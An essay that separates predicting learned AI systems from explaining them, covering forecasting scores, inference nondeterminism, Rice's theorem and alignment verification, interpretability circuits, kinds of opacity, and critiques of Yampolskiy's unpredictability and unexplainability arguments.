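# Unpredictable and Unexplainable: Two Different Limits on What We Know About Learned Systems

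## What it is to predict a system and what it is to explain it

People complain that nobody can predict what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do, and that nobody can explain why it does it. They often make both complaints together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risk by an international group of experts, "how and why" AI models behave in certain ways is often difficult to predict, even for their developers. A passenger in a self-driving car mostly wants to know what the car will do next, while an applicant whose loan a bank's software has refused wants to know why. If the two complaints are really one, an engineer or a lawmaker who meets the passenger's need will also meet the applicant's. Otherwise, they could resolve one complaint and leave the other unresolved.

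### Learned systems

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a person wrote. If tax software charges the wrong amount, a programmer can open the code, find the line that sets the rate and see the mistake. A learned system has no such line because its behaviour comes from weights, numbers that set how strongly each part of a network affects the next. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. The model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results, layer after layer, until the last layer gives a probability for each word that might come next.

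Training sets the network's weights, which start out random and at first produce random output. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the word that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times with other stretches of text. The developers choose the layout of the network, the data and the procedure for shifting the weights, but not the method by which the finished network solves a problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design "the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

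*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the answer and the other to work out the last digit, and combines the results to get 95. Anthropic had trained the model on text without giving it a procedure for arithmetic, so the company's researchers had to look inside the model to discover the procedure it used, much as a neuroscientist investigates a brain.

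### Prediction

A prediction is a statement, made in advance, about what a system will do, which someone can check against what happens. Many claimed predictions don't meet this definition. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) says in *PubTalk 1/2018 — ShakeAlert* (2018) that an earthquake prediction must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. According to the agency, people who say they can predict earthquakes tend not to meet this requirement. They claim success when a quake remotely fits their prediction, even if one of the three was wildly wrong.

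A probability can also count as a prediction, though seismologists prefer to call it a forecast. One dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain, but a hundred dry days with that same forecast can, because it should have rained on about seventy of them.

How much credit a prediction deserves depends on how accurate a forecaster could be by quoting only the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs overall. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as its own research field, illustrates this with six hypothetical self-driving systems that all perform equally well on average, at 62.5%. For one of them, performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is.

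Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car completes 95% of trips on straight roads and 30% on winding ones, and that half of all trips are winding. A forecaster who knows only the base rate predicts a 62.5% chance of success for every trip, while one who checks the map predicts 95% or 30%, depending on the road. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all trips, so lower is better. Using the map improves the score from 0.234 to 0.129 but doesn't make the car any safer.

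That forecaster predicted whether the car would arrive, without trying to predict each turn of the wheel. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concentrates on such indicators, which are measurable results like success or safety, partly because people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. The forecaster's score also doesn't depend on whether a prediction came from physical theory, a table of past results or a hunch.

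### Explanation

An explanation answers a why-question by naming what made the difference to what happened. An accurate description does not necessarily do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species without error but not explain how the bird came to look or behave that way.

A why-question usually contains a contrast, which people often leave unstated. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of a warped electrical conductor. An engineer who asks why it is warped may want to know why this conductor bent when the one beside it stayed straight, or why it is bent now when it was straight last week. A flaw in the metal could answer the first question, and a recent overload the second. Even a true answer doesn't help her if it answers the wrong question.

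Naming what made the difference also means leaving most details out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates Michael Strevens's account of this with a shattered window. The full physical history of the event includes the path of every crack. An explanation of only why the window broke can omit nearly all of that history, because those details affected how the window broke, not whether it did.

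James Woodward's test for what to keep in an explanation is whether it helps answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* applies the test to the electric field around a long charged wire. Changing the density of the charge or bending the wire into a loop changes the field, so charge density and shape belong in the explanation. The wire's colour does not, because changing it has no effect on the field. The same test rules out a man's claim that he has not become pregnant because he takes birth control pills, since he would not have become pregnant without them either.

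Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is causal, and some think mathematics can explain things in a non-causal way. The dispute matters little for AI systems, because people who ask why a system produced an output nearly always want to know what caused it.

### Three why-questions about one output

A person who asks why a learned system gave a certain output may be asking which features of the input mattered (the input question), which parts inside the network produced the output (the parts question), or why training produced a network with those parts (the training question). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that largely separate groups of researchers have worked on the three questions, often with much the same techniques.

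We can ask all three questions about a simple output from OpenAI's study. The company trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, which left few connections to trace. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single quote mark must close with a single one, and text that opens with a double mark must close with a double one. Suppose one of these models closes the text with a single mark. Why did it produce that mark and not a double one?

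The answer to the input question is the opening quotation mark. If it had been double, the model would have closed with a double mark, whereas the letters in between make no difference. Researchers often study the input question this way, by removing or altering part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. With photographs, they cover one patch at a time with a grey square and give the highest scores to the patches whose loss changes the output most.

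OpenAI could give an unusually complete answer to the parts question. Two neurons near the input detect that a quote mark is present and whether it is single or double. Much later in the network, an attention operation, which carries information from earlier words to later ones, copies the type of mark to the end of the string, skipping the text in between. These few parts still performed the task after the researchers removed the rest of the model, but the model failed when they deleted the connections between these parts.

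Anthropic's researchers made a similar check on a harder case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found an internal pattern that represents Texas and replaced it with the one for California, and the model then answered "Sacramento".

The likely answer to the training question is that in working Python code the closing quotation mark matches the opening one, so any shift of the weights towards copying the mark improved the model's guesses. Checking this directly is laborious, because a researcher has to remove one example from the training data, retrain the whole model and see how the output differs. Examples can also matter jointly, and testing every combination of *n* examples would require training 2^*n* models, which is more than a million for twenty examples. In practice, researchers use approximations. The developers'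 choice of network and training procedure also shaped the result.

A person can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. A user who tries different opening marks can settle the input question without seeing a weight. The engineers who traced the quote-mark circuit learned how it works, but that didn't tell them which examples produced it. In the 1980s, Wesley Salmon drew a similar distinction for science in general, between the history that leads up to an event and the internal mechanism that accounts for it.

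### Four combinations

We can use the two definitions to check separately whether people can predict a familiar event and whether they can explain it. There are everyday examples of all four combinations of answers.

| | People can explain it | People cannot explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can predict it** | A solar eclipse | Pain relief from aspirin, before 1971 |
| **People cannot predict it** | The date of an earthquake | An illness of unknown cause and course |

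Astronomers use the same knowledge of orbits to predict the time and path of a solar eclipse many years ahead and to explain it as the Moon passing between the Sun and the Earth.

Aspirin is different. For seven decades after the German firm Bayer began selling it in 1899, doctors could say with fair confidence that a tablet would ease a headache, but not how. Vane and Botting (2003) write that before 1971 "little was known about the real mechanism" of such drugs. In 1971, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's page on *John R. Vane*, the British pharmacologist showed that aspirin inhibits the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances involved when the body is under attack. Before then, doctors could answer the input question, by saying that the headache eased because the patient took aspirin, but not the parts question. A drug trial can establish such a cause, as the Stanford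 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, without revealing anything about the mechanism.

Earthquakes are in the opposite corner of the table because we can explain them but not predict them. The USGS states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it does not expect to know how in the foreseeable future. It can only give the probability of a significant quake in a certain area within a certain number of years. But it can explain the cause. Friction holds two blocks of the Earth's crust together for a long time, and then they slip past each other. This explains why an earthquake struck along that fault and not in a region far from any fault, but not why it struck when it did rather than ten years later. Earthquakes therefore belong in this corner only if the question is why they happen along a particular fault.

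In the remaining case, a patient has an unfamiliar disease, and the doctors can neither find the cause nor tell the family whether to expect a recovery.

### Relative to whom

Aspirin moved from one side of the table to the other in 1971 because people had learned more about it, though the tablet itself was the same. Prediction and explanation both depend on the person, the information that person has and the question asked. The forecasters in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* have very different information. Passengers who want to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely can check the route and the weather. Students deciding whether to trust a chatbot with their homework have only their past experience of its mistakes. A company about to train a new model has no behaviour to observe, so it must estimate performance from the model's planned size, the amount of data and the computing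 power.

The point is more contentious for explanation. An account may enlighten a physicist and baffle everyone else, but van Fraassen went further and held that whether something is an explanation at all depends on the context in which someone asks for it. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) disagree in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that extra complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation. On their view, neural networks are already explainable, and many people who call for "explainability" really want explanations they can follow.

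The distinction is worth keeping because it separates an explanation that nobody has found from one that exists but that its reader cannot understand. It does little to help the applicant who was refused a loan. She asked which fact about her made the difference, and a printout of several billion weights would not tell her, whether or not philosophers would call it an explanation.

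## Unpredictability: what cannot be foreseen, by whom, and in how much detail

A chess computer can be unpredictable to an opponent trying to guess its next move but predictable to a spectator betting only on the winner. Calling a system unpredictable therefore means little until we say who is trying to predict what, in how much detail, and with what knowledge.

### A measure of unpredictability

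*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds these details into a definition. A base system does the original job, such as driving a car, and a separate predictor estimates whether the base system will do it well. The predictor doesn't need to know how to drive. It takes in facts about the trip, the car and the passenger, and gives a probability for an indicator such as safe arrival. The unpredictability of the base system, *Q*, is the score of the best predictor available:

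*Q* = the minimum, over all predictors *f* in *F*, of the average of *S*(*f*(*x*), *v*)

Here *x* is what the forecaster knows about a case, *v* is what happens, and *S* is a penalty for inaccuracy, such as the Brier score. *F* is the set of predictors available to the forecaster, given limited data, time and computing power. Adding predictors to *F* can lower *Q* but never raise it, so a system can become more predictable without changing.

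The six self-driving cars with the same 62.5% average show how much predictability depends on *F*. If every trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who knows only that average gets a Brier score of 0.234 for each car. But suppose car A fails on every winding road and nowhere else, and winding roads make up 37.5% of its trips. A forecaster with a map can then predict every result and score zero.

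Car B's performance depends on fog instead, so its passengers need a weather report but not a map. For cars C and D, forecasters need both. For E and F, simple formulas predict badly even with both. Their failures may follow a more complicated pattern or none at all, and we can't tell which from a bad score alone. A good score doesn't mean the car is good either, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable.

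More information also improves predictions in real data. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents navigate a virtual arena to find a reward, always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the forecast improved the score to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate improved it to 0.176. A trained predictor that also used the size, distance and position of the reward reached 0.154.

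The forecaster can be a person, a separate program or the base system itself. Zhou and colleagues compared how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and a small separate program could predict whether GPT-3 would succeed at tidying up data. For the largest version of GPT-3, the model's own confidence was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125. But the separate program could make its forecast without running GPT-3. By refusing tasks it gave less than a 1% chance of success, it avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

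In later work, Zhou and colleagues found that language models fail more often on questions that people rate as harder. Those ratings would be useful for predicting errors, but people made little use of difficulty when they tried to spot the models' mistakes.

### Chance, small differences and missing information

Even the best predictor can't always get a Brier score of zero. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most accurate forecast is 70%, and its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More data about past tosses won't lower that average.

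Language models seem to contain chance of this kind. The software around the model draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. Users can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable word. Yet Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at temperature zero.

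The main cause is how busy the server is, according to the company's study, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). A server handles many users' requests together, and the number in the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. A machine that kept only three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and get 100, then add another 0.4 and still get 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would then add 0.8 to 100 and round the result to 101.

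tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) gives the results of the company's experiment with Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model. A thousand identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token (a word or piece of a word). When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all thousand answers were identical.

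The variation had looked like chance to the user, but it came from the load on the server, which she couldn't see. Deliberate sampling is similar, because software usually computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users fix the seed for each request. They can then repeat a sampled answer exactly, although the software runs about a third slower on average in this mode.

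Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a rounding error that changes one word can change everything after it. Physicists who study the same sensitivity in the weather call it chaos. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, small rounding differences early on can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

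*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists unpredictability and opacity as separate features of AI systems, and traces unpredictability mainly to training. The training data may cover some situations poorly, or the system may fit its examples so closely that it makes errors on cases between them. In either case, an almost imperceptible change to the input can abruptly change the output, even if the system has stopped learning. A developer who has tested such a system only on familiar cases has little basis for predicting what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

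### Running a copy

Some processes have a shortcut for predicting their later states. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, starting from heads, we know that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without working through each turn. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut, and the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls them computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that nobody has a faster way to learn the state of such a process after a million steps than to work through all million. An essay in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) concludes that most processes are unpredictable because there are too few shortcuts for them all.

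But this conclusion holds only if prediction requires a shortcut. A forecaster with a faster computer or an earlier start can work through every step and still finish before the event. For example, anyone who has a language model's weights can predict its answer to a prompt by running a copy on that prompt first. If the random seed, the settings and the order of the arithmetic all match, the prediction will be exactly right.

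Running a copy of the model to see what it will write meets the definition of a prediction, though some readers may feel that it is just watching the event early. It also clearly separates prediction from explanation. The person who ran the copy knows exactly what the model will write, but has not learned which words in the prompt mattered, which parts of the network produced the answer or why training gave the network those parts.

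Predicting a model's output by running a copy of it requires the exact input, which nobody has in advance for an AI agent that browses the web and reacts to what it finds there. Outsiders also can't run a copy when a company keeps the model's weights secret. And each run predicts only one answer to one prompt, so it can't establish whether some other prompt would lead the model to explain how to make a nerve agent.

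### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "boom". We could take a program that may or may not finish, prevent it from printing anything, and add a last line that prints "boom". The new program prints "boom" if and only if the old one finishes. The checker would therefore answer Turing's question for every program, which is impossible.

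The theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. It doesn't mean that nobody can establish how a particular AI system will behave, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Programmers often prove things about individual programs. For example, a program whose only line prints "hello" will clearly never print "boom".

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this point to neural networks in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, and a tester could in principle try them all and check every output. In practice there are too many to test. A 100-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 possibilities, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

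A network may no longer be guaranteed to finish when engineers run it in a loop, as in an agent that runs until it marks its task complete. Melo and colleagues propose restoring the guarantee with a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. The 2025 version of their paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, disputes this. He accepts that a tester could in principle check one fixed, finite system, although this might take impossibly long. But he argues that a sufficiently general AI would rewrite itself, and a certificate for one version would not cover the next. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

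The result that Gumbau Mezquita derives from Rice's theorem is an obstacle for anyone who wants one automatic test for all self-modifying systems. Like the theorem, it does not show that engineers could never check a particular rewrite of a particular system. For a model with fixed weights and a cap on its running time, the obstacle is the enormous number of inputs, not undecidability.

### Yampolskiy's proof

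A system can also be hard to predict because it is better at something than the person predicting it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a machine that could beat a champion. Arbital names this idea Vinge's Principle after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write a convincing story about a character far more intelligent than himself.

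Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the idea into a proof about superintelligence, meaning a system more intelligent than any person. He wants to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
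3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, no person is as intelligent as a superintelligence, so the supposition is false.

How much this proves depends on how many decisions the supposition covers. If it covers all of them, the contradiction shows only that a person will fail to predict at least one, and they might still foresee 99 in every 100. If it covers just some, the contradiction doesn't arise, because matching a superintelligence now and then doesn't make anyone its equal. A child can predict where a superintelligence will play in noughts and crosses when it has to block a line to avoid losing. Arbital accepts that the principle can fail in games this simple, where people already know the best move.

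The third step, that anyone who makes the same decisions as the superintelligence is as intelligent as it is, is also doubtful. Suppose a woman runs a copy of the superintelligence on her own computer, reads each decision in advance and makes the same one herself. If we leave the computer out when we judge her intelligence, she has matched every decision without being as intelligent, so the third step is false. If we count the computer as part of her, she and the copy together are as intelligent as the superintelligence. But the superintelligence is defined only as surpassing every person, not every person with a copy of it, so there is no contradiction.

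A forecaster may also succeed by spotting a habit. Someone who has watched a grandmaster open a hundred games with the same pawn move can predict the next opening move without being able to explain why it is good.

The remaining, narrower claim is that people can't work out every decision of a superintelligence by unaided reasoning. This is plausible, and it matters in practice if nobody has a copy of the system or enough time to run one. But it follows almost directly from the definition of superintelligence, and we can't infer from it how many decisions people would mispredict, or which ones.

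Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance, and that people may learn to predict an overall outcome without knowing the steps towards it. He also writes that unpredictability is related to unexplainability but "is not the same". His proof doesn't show that people couldn't understand a decision after the superintelligence had made it. Chess players, for instance, often follow the reasons for a move that they would never have found.

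He also reports objections from others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that people could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligences if they knew their builders' values, because such powerful systems would reshape the world to fit those values. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures.

### Predicting the outcome without the steps

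Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. A weak player asked to predict either man's next move can only guess the best move he can see, so he would make the same guess for both. But he can still predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving her to the airport through an unfamiliar city may not know which way the car will turn at any junction, but still be confident that it will get there.

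A person can predict the outcome of a process better than its individual steps. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player named RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you assign a probability to every legal move, and that RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and to have a much better chance against RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably has a strength you missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

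Deep Blue, by contrast, selects its moves because they lead towards a win. Selecting actions by their outcome doesn't require much intelligence. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader compares Deep Blue to a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the temperature of the room next week but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat responds to these disturbances as they happen, so we don't have to foresee them to predict the temperature.

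Such forecasts depend on knowing what the system aims at and how well it can achieve those aims. The visitor can predict her arrival only because she believes that her friend wants her to catch the flight and can find the way. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rule it used to judge positions, so they knew that it would try to win. The developers of a learned system choose how to train it but don't write its aims in this way. They can infer its aims from its past behavior, as chess fans infer Kasparov's strength from his results, but they must assume that it will keep the same aims in new conditions.

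A process with no aim can also be easier to predict in outline than in detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

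The two physicists grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without tracking the cells inside. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Under rule 146, for example, individual cells change in a seemingly random way. But if we group the cells in threes and count a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow the very simple rule 128. A block stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so we can predict that any solid stretch of 1s will shrink steadily from its ends without computing the individual cells.

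The evidence is thinner for the hardest processes. Of the 256 rules, only rule 110 was known for certain to be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simple, predictable version of it, but this version predicts only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. That is a correct prediction about an irreducible process, but it would interest few people. They found no coarser version for 16 rules, including rule 30, and could not tell whether this was due to a lack of computing power or something deeper.

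Less detailed predictions aren't always easier to make. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a classifier that gives every input the same label. Suppose an email filter marks every message "not spam". Anyone can predict its exact output and explain it completely. But to predict whether it will be right about the next message, a forecaster has to work out whether that message is spam, and knowing how the filter works doesn't help.

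## Unexplainability: what is missing when nobody can say why

A loan applicant who asks why a bank's software refused her may get no answer for different reasons. The bank may know why and keep it secret. It may send her a page of statistics she doesn't know how to read. Or the software may be a neural network so complicated that the bank's own engineers can't tell her what decided the case. In all three cases the software is opaque to her, meaning she can't follow its workings well enough to answer her question, but each calls for a different kind of help.

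### Kinds of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016: secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering a bank to disclose its lending method, which may turn out to be a scorecard with five questions. An adviser who knows statistics can make up for a loan applicant's lack of expertise. Neither remedy works against complexity, because experts given a bank's large neural network would still face billions of numbers.

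The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, gave a more general definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that matter for understanding or judging its result). The word "all" makes this demanding. OpenAI's researchers know how their small model matches quotation marks, so they can explain why it closed a string with a single mark. But they haven't traced everything else it does, so the model as a whole is still opaque to them.

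Humphreys also described a stronger condition, in which a person could never know all the relevant elements because of the kind of creature she is. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, similarly distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from systems that are opaque in principle. A model is opaque in practice if it has too many weights for anyone to check, or if its developers retrain it every few weeks, before anyone can finish reviewing it. One of their examples of opacity in principle is a system whose underlying mathematics nobody knows yet, but such a system is opaque only in practice if somebody might later work the mathematics out.

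Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish the opacity of the function a network has learned from the opacity of the process by which the network learned it. They call the first "prediction opacity" because researchers often call a network's output a prediction. The term does not refer to whether anyone can foresee that output.

The opacity of the learning process concerns the training question. Developers can record every weight at every step of training and still be surprised by the result. In a phenomenon called grokking, for example, a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples.

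Stein and Raidl attribute this opacity to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. The result of training depends on the random starting weights and the training data, and each adjustment affects the ones that follow. They compare the sensitivity to starting weights to that of a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny nudge determines which way it rolls.

Sensitivity alone needn't prevent an explanation. It makes the ball's path hard to predict, but once the ball has rolled down the left side, a gust of wind from the right may explain why. Training is harder to explain because it involves an enormous number of nudges, each dependent on the ones before it. Developers could repeat the training exactly and get the same network, but this wouldn't explain the result any more than running a copy of a model would.

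### Having an explanation and being able to follow it

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher defend their view that a complex explanation is still an explanation by going through four well-known accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. In the oldest, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948, scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the facts of the case. For example, a steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract iron and steel and someone had brought a magnet close. We could replace the law about magnets with ten more detailed laws that together imply it. The explanation would be longer and harder to understand, but we could still deduce the ball's movement from it.

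Erasmus and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a network that labels images. To explain a label, an engineer would list every weight, every number that encodes the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable label. The label follows from this list by arithmetic, and on their view the list is already an explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. An interpretation may cover all or part of the network, and may be exact or approximate.

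In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), the philosopher Páez replies that the claim is trivial if it means only that every output has causes, known or not, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of those causes.

One of his main reasons is that a law has to be general. Hempel insisted that a list of particular facts, however long, is not a law. A description of a trained network is such a list, because it gives the values of weights that suit one set of training data. His other main reason is that nobody can verify the list. Many different settings of the weights would make a network equally accurate, so we can't establish which of them produced the output.

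The point about verification seems wrong for anyone who has the network. Many settings of the weights may fit the training data equally well, but the developer's computer stores only one, and the developer can read it. Páez's argument works better for outsiders who see only the answers from a company's network, but their difficulty is that the company keeps the network secret.

His point about laws is stronger, but it counts only against accounts of explanation that require laws. On Woodward's account, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different, and researchers can find that out for a network by changing something and running it again. A printout of all the weights is a poor explanation on this account because it doesn't show which weights made a difference, while the quotation-mark circuit is a good one because it does. Páez may be right about the printout,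 but it doesn't follow that nobody can explain what networks do.

In an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez recommends aiming for understanding instead, which he thinks a simplified model can provide even if it is partly false. Physicists do something similar when they ignore friction to calculate how a block slides down a slope. In AI, an engineer may train a short decision tree to imitate a large network and show people the tree.

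The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, says of such stand-ins that "Explanations must be wrong". If the tree always agreed with the network, the bank could use the tree instead. This is a fair warning about stand-ins, which a bank may present as the model that made the decision, but it doesn't apply to a circuit that researchers find inside the network itself.

### The loan model with a hundred features

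Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, bases an impossibility argument on a similar dilemma. He uses "unexplainability" to mean that nobody can explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He accepts that simple systems, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, don't have this problem, and his main concern is superintelligence.

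Yampolskiy's example is a mortgage lender's neural network that considers a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and the network's weights would be accurate but not much use to the applicant. One that named only the top two facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them. He concludes that the short explanation is inaccurate.

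Suppose the lender simply adds up points for the hundred facts and approves anyone who reaches 600. An applicant scores 570, and a missed payment last year cost her 50 points. The lender tells her that it refused her because of the missed payment. This explanation leaves out the other 99 facts, but it is true that if those had stayed the same and she had not missed the payment, she would have scored 620 and got the loan. The explanation doesn't imply that the lender ignored her income or her age. An explanation can therefore be incomplete without being inaccurate, although Yampolskiy treats incomplete explanations as inaccurate.

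The short explanation has a weakness. A pay rise worth 40 points would also have got her the loan, so "your income was too low" is just as true. When several short explanations are accurate, the lender can pick the one that suits it best.

Other decisions may have no short explanation of this kind. A second applicant might also score 570 but gain at most one point from improving any single fact about herself. She would need to improve at least thirty of them to get the loan. The lender could still truthfully tell her that she fell slightly short on many things, and give her the list.

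With a neural network, even that might be impossible. The facts interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, and there may be no list of separate contributions. So Yampolskiy is right to suspect that some decisions can't be explained both briefly and accurately. His example doesn't show that any particular decision is one of these, or how common they are.

### The argument from compression

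To prove that unexplainable decisions must exist, Yampolskiy turns to data compression. A lossless compression program shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly, but no such program can shorten every file. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one digit, and the empty string. If a program shortened all eight, at least two would become the same shorter string, and nobody could tell which original to restore. The same holds at any length, since there are 2^*N* strings of *N* digits and only 2^*N* − 1 shorter ones.

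Yampolskiy's argument then runs as follows:

1. An AI's decision depends entirely on its input data and its model, and a single number can encode both.
2. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
3. Explaining a decision is therefore a kind of lossless compression.
4. Some numbers can't be compressed without loss, so some decisions can't be explained.

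The counting is correct, and it supports a stronger claim than he makes. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more, so nearly all strings are almost incompressible. But this is a fact about all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. The data and models behind real decisions are a tiny and unusual selection of them. Training adjusts a network to pick up patterns in its data, and files with patterns tend to compress well. The argument doesn't show that even one decision made by a real system is incompressible.

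A bigger problem lies between the second and third steps. Lossless compression keeps all the information in a file, but an explanation, in Yampolskiy's own words, has to keep only what is relevant to the decision, which can be far less. The lender can tell the first applicant why she was refused without giving her enough information to rebuild its scoring system.

A decision can have a simple explanation even when the system behind it can barely be compressed. Imagine a lender that stores a million digits drawn at random. Almost certainly, no program could make that list much shorter. The lender refuses an applicant if the digit at the position matching her customer number is odd. If customer 4,021 asks why she was refused, the lender can answer that the digit at position 4,021 is a 7. That explanation is accurate, and anyone can follow it. It is a terrible reason to refuse a loan, but whether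 a reason is good is separate from whether someone can state it.

Yampolskiy considers an AI that avoids the problem by making only decisions it can explain. He objects that it would sometimes have to pass over the best decision. This would be a real drawback if the best decision were sometimes unexplainable, which the compression argument was meant to prove.

### The queen sacrifice

Yampolskiy also argues for "incomprehensibility", the claim that for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, if a superintelligent chess program sacrifices its queen, a proof that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves would explain the move.

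A strong club player watching the game might not foresee the sacrifice, and might take it for a blunder when it comes. If the program then shows the moves that follow, and the opponent has only one legal reply each time, she has 23 moves to check, twelve by the program and eleven by its opponent. After checking them, she knows why the sacrifice works. So the example describes a decision she couldn't predict but could explain afterwards, which is the opposite of what Yampolskiy wants to establish.

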